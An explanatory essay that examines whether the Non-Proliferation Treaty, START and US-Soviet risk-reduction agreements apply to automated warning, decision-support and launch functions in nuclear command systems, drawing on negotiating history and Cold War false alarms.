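# What the NPT and START treaties cover, and whether they reach automated nuclear command systems

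## How nuclear command systems work and which parts can be automated

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, restricts which states may hold nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START, limited how many warheads and delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry warheads to their targets) the United States and Russia could deploy, until New START expired in February 2026 (official statement to the U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). States control these weapons through a separate system called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures they use to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use, and send or withhold launch orders. Whether a treaty about weapons also covers automated NC3 depends on what NC3 does and which of its steps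 a machine can take over.

More is public about the American system than about any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites some estimates that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that developed over decades under two competing demands, that a presidential order must always get through and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

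Automation here means a machine performing a step that a person would otherwise perform. The machine may follow fixed rules that an engineer wrote, as Cold War computers did, or rules that software derived from many examples, which is machine learning.

### One launch order, step by step

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Their data would go to ground stations and from there to three command posts: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces from Omaha, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Machines have done much of this work since the 1950s. SAGE, an air-defence system, used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that directed fighters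 and anti-aircraft missiles. A radar system to detect ballistic missiles followed in 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s.

Machine learning would serve as a better filter at this stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to estimate from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures on file, or flag a sensor that starts giving odd readings. Such software is limited by its training data, though, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack and it has to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations.

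Next, people have to work out whether the attack is real. Early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM first tell their commanders how confident they are. They look for evidence from two kinds of sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. The ground radars reach about 3,000 miles and can detect a missile in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. Computers use fixed rules to combine the tracks and estimate where the missiles will land. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect machine learning to merge more sources faster and to tell warheads from decoys. They present this as an assumption drawn from official documents and research centres.

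If confidence is high enough, an emergency conference brings in increasingly senior people and eventually the president. The STRATCOM commander explains the options, which planners have prepared long in advance. They are in a "black book" that a military aide carries wherever the president goes; one former aide compared the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. Preparing fixed options in advance was the Cold War solution to having little time to decide. STRATCOM can also build a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, because planners and lawyers still have to review it.

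Besides sorting data for this step, machine learning could keep target lists current, draft options and rank them. Experience in conventional forces gives some idea of the gain. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

The president then decides alone. No adviser has to agree, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on launch authority gives the usual estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose. No known American system automates this choice. The nearest Cold War substitute was pre-delegation, in which a leader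 gives launch authority in advance for use under stated conditions. The Soviet Union took this idea furthest in its Perimeter system. The president can also wait, since submarines at sea might well survive a first strike. Defenders of the present arrangement cite this option when critics object to the time pressure.

A president who orders a launch must prove his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only identifies him to the command centre and does not launch any weapons. Checking it is a fixed-rule task, because the code either matches or it doesn't. Machine learning has no obvious use here, and software that returns probabilities would only introduce errors. In a policy statement in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Congress said that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including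 the validation of communications from command authorities.

The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. The message can go out within a minute over cables, satellites and command aircraft. In 1961, the United States developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a transmitter carried on a missile that would broadcast launch codes from above if leaders could no longer transmit orders. Software could now route messages around damaged or jammed links faster than any operator. Saltini and colleagues think this use could become increasingly important.

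In the missile fields, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Every crew compares the launch order with codes from a locked safe, enters the plan number and turns its keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall them. The flight is automatic once the keys have turned, as it was in the 1960s. Engineers could have automated the key turn long ago, but the designers wanted a launch to depend on people.

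Sending the order and firing a land-based missile together take about three minutes. The rest of the half hour goes to working out what is happening and deciding how to respond, so anyone hoping to save time with software will look first at automating assessment and advice.

### Automated warning, decision support and automatic launch

Arguments about "AI in nuclear command" often conflate three very different uses of computers. In automated warning, a machine reports incoming missiles. In decision support, software filters data, assesses the threat or proposes options, but a human still formally makes the decision. In automatic launch, a machine starts the launch when certain conditions are met, without requiring human approval.

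Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, says in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that people misstate the American position as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He wants AI used throughout the nuclear command system, especially for detection and early warning, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. Daryl Kimball, who directs an advocacy group in Washington, doubts that this decision can be separated so neatly from the rest of the system. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, and to commanders who receive a list of possible responses written by an algorithm.

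McGuire is right that automated warning and automatic launch are different things, and a ban that treated them alike would also prohibit sensors that reduce false alarms. But Kimball's worry is persuasive because a president with under ten minutes to decide cannot redo an assessment from the raw data. His approval adds rather little unless somebody earlier in the chain has had the time and the standing to question the automated assessment.

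On three occasions in the Cold War, officers judged that a warning of nuclear attack was false. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a mass Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches. In June 1980, a faulty chip made displays show missile counts that changed erratically. Bomber crews started their engines while officers again checked the sensors and found no attack. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight glinting off high cloud as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

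A program could do most of what the Americans did in 1979 and 1980, since comparing a display with its sources follows fixed rules. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate because it rested on a view of what an attacker would want, and there is no archive of past nuclear attacks to train software on. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, so his case is hard to treat as proof that human judgement is reliable. People also cause false alarms. Knight-Boyle recalls that in 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a missile alert to the whole state, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message.

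### What is public about AI in nuclear command in 2026

American officials say they want AI in NC3, but they say much less about where. STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement was the first to include a section on NC3 and AI. In it, the commander called AI central to modernization for processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions, and promised that human judgement would stay final. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, went further in March 2026, saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analyzing large data streams. Kimball quotes the passage in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

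That is still a description of STRATCOM's mission, which includes much besides warning and launch. Correll's remarks at the command's annual symposium are similarly vague. According to Salem's trade-press report *STRATCOM*, he listed NC3 modernization and the integration of AI and autonomous systems as separate items, so it is unclear how far they overlap. Agahi describes more concrete work at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which in 2026 announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. She says that existing warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators interpret the incoming data.

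Beyond this, much of what is said about AI in nuclear command is inference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) opens with the claim that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. That is easy to accept for automation, but for AI it depends on how broadly the term is used. Saltini and colleagues, from the same institute, think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway. Part of their evidence is that two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have worked with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories do research and do not run the warning and launch system, and one stated purpose of Anthropic's work was to find out what risks its models pose in the nuclear domain. Scharre and Depp (2026), two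 analysts who also wrote on the subject in 2024, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one use in NC3 they mention is cybersecurity.

Outsiders have even less evidence about Russia and China. The Arms Control Association editorial asserts that both militaries, like the American one, are racing to put AI tools into nuclear command, but it names no Russian or Chinese system. Saltini and colleagues observe that China's command system is simpler and has no Cold War hardware, so new technology could be added quickly, though this is not evidence that China has done so. In the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Biden, calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret". In November 2024, China and the United States publicly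 agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers automatic launch but not warning or decision support.

### What arms control can limit, and what others can check

An agreement can limit numbers, as New START did. It can limit technical features, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did by banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles within a certain range band, whatever warhead they carried. It can also limit what a state does with the forces it keeps (its conduct), such as by requiring notice before a test launch.

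A rule on automation could restrict conduct, such as "Only a human may order a launch", or a technical feature, such as "No warning computer may have a working connection to the launch circuits". A state would have to look for quite different things to check whether its rival obeyed each rule, even though the two would sound much the same in a speech.

Verification means checking whether a state is complying with a treaty. Its oldest tool is national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. These work well on large objects that are in the open at least some of the time. Satellites can count silos, submarines in port and bombers on an airfield. Radars and listening posts can track a test flight to estimate a missile's range and how many warheads it releases. Remote sensors cannot see under the nose cone of a missile in its silo, so to check what is there, negotiators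 have turned to declarations, data exchanges and on-site inspections.

Remote sensing reveals less about command systems. A satellite can photograph a radar, an antenna field, a command aircraft or the entrance to a bunker, but it cannot show whether the software inside advises an officer or bypasses him. Two command posts that look identical may differ only in their code. An inspector on site would also have trouble, since the operators could load another version after he left. Few states would let him in, because how launch orders travel is about the most useful thing an attacker could learn. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an inspector checking nuclear command would see much of the conventional side too.

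## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: what its articles require

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty does not limit warhead numbers or regulate how a nuclear-weapon state runs its forces.

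King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats, counts 191 parties. The figure includes North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving and has since tested nuclear weapons. Whether its withdrawal was valid is still legally disputed. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined. The 1967 cut-off makes it hard for them to do so, since they would have to disarm and join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Any requirement the NPT might place on command systems would therefore not bind these three states.

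### What each article does

In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Article I commits each nuclear-weapon state not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over either "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. Each also undertakes not to help, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive from anyone these weapons or devices, or control over them. They also undertake not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in manufacturing them.

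The treaty does not define "manufacture". The fullest account of the drafting is Shaker (2016), a history by an Egyptian diplomat that first appeared in 1980. It describes how Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. The United States declined to give a full definition but offered examples. A prototype would count, and so would a component with no use outside a nuclear explosive, but enriching uranium under inspection would not. Launch-control software is not part of the explosive, so a non-nuclear-weapon state that wrote it would probably not be manufacturing a weapon. However, the American test did consider purpose, and other governments would want to know what the software was for.

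Article III provides for safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Safeguards apply to uranium, thorium and plutonium. Inspectors can weigh a fuel element, seal a container or compare a plant's records with its stocks, but a warning computer contains no nuclear material for them to check. Only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards, so the five parties that have nuclear command systems are exempt. The article's export rule covers only fissionable material and equipment for processing, using or producing it.

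Article IV protects every party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls for the parties to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea since abandoned, and Article VII preserves the right of groups of states to set up nuclear-weapon-free zones. None of these articles covers command systems. Article VI, on disarmament negotiations, is more likely to apply and needs separate discussion.

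A government that wanted to add a rule on automation could propose an amendment under Article VIII. With 191 parties, 64 would have to request a conference to consider it, and 96 would have to vote in favour. The 96 must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time, so any one of these could block it. The amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it. The parties have never amended the treaty. Article VIII also provides for a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working.

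Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the Security Council what those events are. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

### Can a computer be a "recipient"?

The best textual case that the NPT already covers automation rests on Article I, which forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring control of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". Suppose such a state installs a program that launches its missiles when sensors report an attack, with no human approval. Control has then passed from the leader to the program. The word "whatsoever" is very broad, and Poland's delegate remarked during the negotiations that such words allow no exception.

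The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for testing a reading like this. Under Article 31, interpreters must read a treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of what the parties later agreed or consistently did. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 lets them consult the negotiating records. The Convention came a year after the NPT, but lawyers apply these rules to the NPT because they reflect customary law.

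Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, applies the rules to nuclear sharing, in which a nuclear power stations weapons with its allies and involves them in planning. Neither she nor Shaker discusses machines, so extending Article I to software is exploratory, as are the answers that follow.

The ordinary meanings of "transfer" and "control" at first support the argument. Hood quotes dictionary definitions of "transfer" as conveying something from one person, place or situation to another, and as making over possession or control. "Control" can mean having power over something, or restraining or directing it. A program that can fire missiles on its own has power over them in any normal sense. One legal interpretation, taken by itself, would outlaw automatic launch. Shaker adopts the law professor Eric Stein's view that nuclear-weapon states may not hand over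 custody of their weapons or "give up their power to make the final decision on firing".

The argument fails because a government's own computer is not a "recipient". Shaker takes the word to cover states, groups of states, and physical and legal persons. The computer is none of these. It is part of the armed forces' equipment, like a radar or a launch console. If it counted as a recipient, so would the two officers with keys in a missile field, and any pre-delegation of launch authority to a submarine captain would breach the NPT. A captain may refuse to fire and a program will not, which is a very good reason to keep the captain, but this difference affects how well the state decides. Article I is about whether the decision still belongs to that state. Stein's formula concerns the same question, since he was explaining what it means not to transfer control to somebody else.

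The argument also implies that Article I forbids a president to take advice, which cannot be right. If a "directing influence" is enough for control, then software that ranks strike options has control, and so do the adviser who briefs the president and, arguably, the analyst who prepares the briefing.

The treaty's preamble opens with the devastation of nuclear war and the need to make every effort to avert the danger of one, and automatic launch might well increase that danger. But the treaty's method is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which the next paragraph of the preamble records the parties as believing would seriously enhance the danger of war. A preamble can help to choose between two possible meanings of an article, but it cannot add a duty on a different subject. Hood finds the treaty's purpose of limited help even on nuclear sharing, because the parties disagree about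 what proliferation is. Still, every definition in that dispute requires somebody other than the original owner to gain something, so none covers a nuclear power that keeps the same missiles and adds a new computer.

### What the negotiators meant by control

The history of the word supports the same reading. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, the Soviet Union promised at the end of the 1950s to help China acquire nuclear weapons, while the United States considered sharing its own with allies. The Soviet Union fell out with China before handing anything over. The American idea became the multilateral force, a plan for NATO members to jointly own, crew and command nuclear weapons. This plan was the main obstacle when eighteen governments negotiated the NPT at a disarmament committee in Geneva.

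The Western delegations were willing to let allies take part as long as the United States kept a veto. Britain's delegate said that proliferation occurs when a non-nuclear state or group can fire nuclear weapons without an "explicit and concurrent decision" by a nuclear power. The word "concurrent" is relevant to automation because a program set up years before a war is not a concurrent decision, but the British definition applies only when a non-nuclear state or group does the firing.

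The Soviet delegation thought a veto was a poor basis for a treaty. In 1966 it asked what would happen if the allies rejected the veto at a crucial moment, if they found a way to unlock the weapons, or if NATO ceased to exist. The Americans pointed to the codes and electronic devices that prevented unauthorized use. The two sides therefore discussed command technology in Geneva, but as a means of keeping control in American hands.

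A rejected Soviet draft of September 1965 came closer to covering command systems than anything in the final treaty. It would have prohibited giving the soldiers of non-nuclear states control over the "emplacement and use" of nuclear weapons, even under an alliance's command, and sharing any information that could serve the use of nuclear weapons. The ban on sharing information would plausibly have covered the export of targeting or launch software to an ally, and perhaps its manuals. The United States objected that this ban would stop NATO from consulting its members about nuclear strategy or training their forces. In the autumn of 1966 the two sides compromised. The United States gave up the multilateral force, and the Soviet Union stopped insisting on an end to existing arrangements. The ban on sharing information was dropped, and the treaty left "control" undefined.

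The United States then told its allies how it read the result. US Department of State's *Interpretations Regarding Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty Formulations* (1967), a note of February 1967 meant above all to reassure West Germany, had as its key point that the treaty deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted. The final version of 28 April 1967 is an annex to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. It consists of four questions and answers:

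- "Nuclear weapons" means bombs and warheads. The treaty does not prohibit the transfer of delivery vehicles or delivery systems, or of control over them, if no bombs or warheads go with them.
- Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence, provided that no transfer of weapons or control results.
- The United States may keep weapons that it owns and controls on allied territory. No transfer takes place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and from then on the treaty would no longer apply.
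- A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France, if it ran its own defence and foreign policy.

None of the answers mentions automation, but the first two affect whether the treaty restricts it. If the treaty permits whatever it does not mention, it permits automation. If Article I covers bombs and warheads but not delivery systems, it also excludes nearly all NC3 equipment. An American company could then sell an ally a missile with its fire-control software, as long as the sale did not include a warhead.

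It is doubtful, though, whether the American answers bind anyone except the United States and perhaps its allies. Under Article 32, records of a negotiation count only if they show an understanding common to all the negotiators. The Soviet Union saw the answers in April 1967 and did not object. Yet Nicholas Katzenbach, then Under Secretary of State, wrote a year later that Moscow "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". Shaker reports that key members of the Geneva committee also saw the answers, but Hood finds no sign that all its members did. The US government published them on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of them.

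This matters for nuclear sharing. American bombs are still in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and allied crews train to use them in a war. Russia announced a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023 and cited the American one as its precedent. Pacific Forum (2025) draws on Alberque's archival research to defend NATO's practice as compliant with the NPT against a critical Chinese report. Hood concludes that the text can be read either way on whether stationing, training and joint planning are allowed, but that handing over weapons in wartime would be a breach. Nothing in the treaty suspends it in a war, and a state that wants to be free of it has to withdraw under Article X. Hood's legal argument is stronger, since what two superpowers privately tolerated cannot determine the meaning of a treaty that a hundred other governments signed.

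Who is right matters little for automation, however. India wanted a ban on proliferation in any form and later complained that the text did not cover stationing or the training of foreign soldiers. Burma wanted it "watertight". Even these delegations, the strictest in Geneva, worried about weapons or influence reaching other countries. In the positions that Hood and Shaker record, nobody raises the possibility of a nuclear power passing the decision to its own machine.

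### Software from a private or foreign supplier

A supplier is more plausibly a "recipient" than a computer is, because a company is a legal person. During the treaty negotiations, in September 1967, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) proposed that each nuclear-weapon state should ensure that no person, company or other body under its jurisdiction took part in anything Article I prohibits. Its delegate argued that private firms play a large part in the arms business and that national laws differ. The Soviet Union replied that Articles I and II already covered every possible recipient, including private individuals and associations. The United States answered that its own laws kept the government in control of work on nuclear weapons. Egypt did not pursue the proposal. Shaker adds that a state would in any case be responsible for breaches by persons under its jurisdiction.

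Both superpowers thus accepted that the treaty left no gap for private firms. A government that buys launch software from a firm breaches the NPT only if the seller acquires control of the weapons. Shaker's discussion of "two-key" arrangements, under which an ally that hosts American weapons can veto their use, suggests what might count as control. He doubts that the veto gives the ally control, because it is an extra safeguard and falls short of the positive, final power to decide.

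The same test works for a supplier, though this application is new. A company that delivers a program and keeps no access to it has no control over the weapons. If it could switch the program off remotely, it would have something like the ally's veto, which would probably be lawful. If its engineers could send an update that made the system issue a valid launch order, and the government could not stop them, the company would have the power to fire. Article I would then apply, just as it would if the company held the launch codes on paper.

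Decision support falls between these cases and comes closest to what governments are buying. A supplier whose software assesses threats for a nuclear power influences the decision without making it. On the American reading of 1967, this resembles allied consultation, which the treaty does not deal with. On the stricter reading, which non-aligned states have long favoured, any outside role in nuclear decisions is suspect, so a government could at least object to a foreign supplier. Hood finds that the text supports both readings, so the objection would not be absurd. It would be hard to prove, however, because the government would have to show that a vendor's model had influenced a decision inside another state's command post.

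Article II stops non-nuclear-weapon states from seeking or receiving help with nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not stop them from giving such help to a nuclear power. Shaker mentions the sale of uranium for weapons, which the NPT would allow but Canada refuses as a matter of policy. A Canadian or German firm could therefore write warning software for the Pentagon without putting its government in breach. Nuclear powers may also help each other, but they may not transfer weapons or control over them. The United States supplied Britain's Polaris missiles, and the treaty was drafted with that cooperation in mind. An American firm can therefore supply the British command system but must not be able to fire British warheads.

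### Article VI and the duty to negotiate

Article VI obliges every party, including those without nuclear weapons, "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" relating to an early end to the nuclear arms race and to nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The words "relating to" are loose, so a rule that only a human may order a launch could count as a measure against one part of the arms race if it kept rivals from racing to automate their forces, even though it would not remove any warheads.

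The leading authority on Article VI is an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice gave on 8 July 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges held, on the president's casting vote, that such threat or use would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide definitively whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. They found unanimously that Article VI requires states to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament "in all its aspects" and to bring the talks "to a conclusion". The duty to conclude the talks goes beyond the literal wording of Article VI, and Hood notes that some scholars think the Court went too far. The opinion does not bind states, but many NPT parties still cite it.

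The Court did not consider who or what should give a launch order. Its phrase "in all its aspects" describes disarmament, not command systems, which a state can automate or not at any number of warheads. The Court's remarks on use are more directly relevant. It held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with humanitarian law, and that conclusion does not depend on whether a person or a program started the launch. However, the requirement applies to the result and does not regulate how a state organizes its decision.

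Good faith has a fairly definite meaning in law. In a 1969 dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the same Court held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not when one side insists on its own position and will not contemplate any change. A nuclear-weapon state would breach Article VI if it refused to discuss anything, but not if it negotiated seriously about warheads and declined to discuss its computers, because the article leaves the choice of measures to the parties. The parties can put a rule on NC3 on the agenda, but none of them has a right to demand one.

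Hood draws a stronger conclusion from Article VI. She argues that if the parties must make progress towards disarmament, they should by now have started to give up nuclear sharing, and that Russia's move into Belarus was a step backwards and can be seen as a violation. The same reasoning could apply to command systems, since a government that spends heavily on new ones evidently plans to keep its weapons for decades. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair’s summary* (2024), which the chair wrote on his own authority after a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, records a similar concern among many states that modernization programmes suggest an intention to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. One state replied that its programmes were fully compatible with its commitments.

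The analogy is still weak, because Russia put nuclear weapons in a country that had none, while a new warning computer doesn't move any weapons. The argument would also count against every improvement, including a sensor that prevents false alarms. An objection to automatic launch needs a rule that distinguishes it from such improvements, and Article VI does not contain one.

### The commitments of 2000 and 2010

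The parties came closest to addressing automated nuclear command systems in two Review Conference documents. In the Final Document of 2000, they agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including "concrete agreed measures to further reduce the operational status" of nuclear weapon systems and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policies to minimize the risk of their use. Operational status means how ready a weapon is to fire. American land-based missiles, which crews can launch within minutes, have a very high status, while a missile whose warhead is stored some distance away has a low one.

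Three of the seven points in Action 5 of the 2010 action plan also address these issues. The nuclear-weapon states are to discuss policies that could prevent the use of nuclear weapons and lessen the danger of war, to consider the legitimate interest of other states in a lower operational status, and to reduce the risk of accidental use. The United States and the Soviet Union had made a similar promise about accidental use in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

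None of these points mentions computers, but two affect automation. Lowering the operational status of nuclear weapons would remove much of the reason to automate. If a missile takes a day to make ready, there is little need for software that shortens the assessment by four minutes. "Accidental use" would naturally include a launch caused by a machine's mistake, such as one based on the false missile counts of June 1980 if officers had believed them. But the commitment does not specify how to prevent accidental use. A commander who thinks, perhaps correctly, that better software will catch false alarms can cite Action 5 in favour of more automation.

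The legal weight of these documents depends on whether the parties were agreeing on how to interpret the treaty when they adopted them. According to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, a decision by a conference of parties can count as a subsequent agreement under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, or as subsequent practice, but only if it expresses such agreement in substance. Hood finds one example in the Final Declaration of 1985, where the parties wrote of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". She takes this to confirm that Articles I and II apply in wartime. The phrase is limited evidence for that reading, particularly because it describes an objective, although it is consistent with the rest of the text.

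Action 5 is further from being an interpretation of the treaty. It lists what the nuclear powers should "discuss", "consider" and "reduce", but defines none of the treaty's terms. It is best seen as a political commitment, though it carries some indirect legal weight. The parties agreed by consensus that operational status and accidents belong among the steps towards disarmament, which makes it harder to claim that a rule on NC3 could never be an "effective measure" under Article VI. Even so, many parties insisted at the 2024 meeting that measures to reduce risk complement disarmament and cannot substitute for it.

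The commitments have not lapsed. The parties affirmed their validity in 2024, according to the chair's summary, and under the 2026 agenda in King's College London's collection, delegates were to take both documents into account. At the 2024 meeting, some states also supported further work by the nuclear powers on the danger that artificial intelligence could multiply nuclear risks. But the Review Conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a substantive document, and the 2026 conference did not adopt its drafts on AI.

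The treaty does not say that control under Article I means a human decision, but in principle a future conference could. If all the parties declared this, later interpreters would have to take it into account, even without an amendment to the treaty. The draft rules of procedure for the 2026 conference allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if efforts to reach consensus failed. Such a vote would be of little use here, because the Commission's test is agreement between the parties, and the states most likely to be outvoted are those with nuclear weapons.

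## US-Soviet agreements against accidental nuclear war

Between 1963 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded a series of agreements to prevent a nuclear war that neither side wanted. These agreements are older and legally stronger than the promise in the NPT's 2010 action plan to reduce the risk of accidental use. They bind both governments under international law, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. Several deal directly with warning systems, missile launches and the links between leaders. Most of the duties concern what each government must tell the other and how soon. One article of the 1971 agreement concerns how each state guards its own weapons against an accidental launch.

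The first agreement set up the hotline, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown how much leaders needed a fast, direct link. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States proposed one in a paper that December and considered it unnecessary to list every situation for its use in advance. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, each government agreed to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver messages from the other head of government promptly to its own. The annex mostly covers teleprinters. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, and each side supplied the other with four sets of machines.

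The delivery clause slightly constrains a state's internal arrangements because it requires a message to reach a particular person. A government whose software held back some incoming messages would have trouble reconciling that with prompt delivery. *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, an inventory from Harvard's Russia Matters project, places the American terminal in the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon post that also receives missile warnings. Even so, the clause does not limit how far a state can automate warning or launch.

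### The 1971 agreement and faulty software

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War came out of the first talks on limiting strategic arms. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, trace what each side wanted. The Soviet Union asked for safeguards against unauthorized launches, common action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The United States preferred notices, including notices of interference with early-warning or command systems. The text that the two governments signed on 30 September 1971 follows the American list fairly closely, and the Soviet interest in safeguards seems to survive in Article 1:

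- Under Article 1, each party undertakes to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its organizational and technical arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons.
- Article 2 requires immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.
- Article 3 requires immediate notice if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems.
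- Article 4 requires advance notice of a planned missile launch that will go beyond a party's own territory in the direction of the other.

The agreement does not mention computers, so whether Article 1 covers a launch caused by faulty software is a matter of interpretation. It most clearly covers a launch caused by a bug that makes a command system send a valid launch order that nobody gave. That launch is both accidental and unauthorized, so the technical arrangements against it must include the software. This holds whether an engineer wrote the faulty rule or a program derived it from examples.

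A launch is harder to classify when an automatic system works as designed but acts on false sensor data. The launch is arguably authorized, because the leader approved the launch conditions in advance, just as pre-delegation authorizes a submarine captain. It is still accidental in the ordinary sense, because the leader meant to answer an attack and there was none.

A president could order a launch because software has reported an attack that is not happening. This case is the closest to what governments are now buying. The order would be deliberate and authorized, but the arrangements in Article 1 of the 1971 agreement are better read as including the checks by which officers catch a false alarm, as NORAD's did in 1979. The agreement's stated aim is to reduce the risk of war, and Article 3 treats doubtful detections as part of the same problem. A government that wanted a narrower reading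 could argue that a launch based on a bad assessment is a miscalculation, which Article 1 does not mention. It could cite the preamble of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), which lists "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" as separate causes of nuclear war. But that preamble is weak evidence of what "accidental" meant in 1971, because it was written sixteen years later.

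Article 1 therefore probably covers all three cases, but the phrase "as it deems necessary" removes most of the obligation by letting each party judge whether its own arrangements are good enough. FAS paraphrases the article as a pledge to take the measures "each considers necessary" both to maintain and to improve safeguards. On that reading, a state that replaced its launch officers with a program could argue that it no longer considered the officers necessary.

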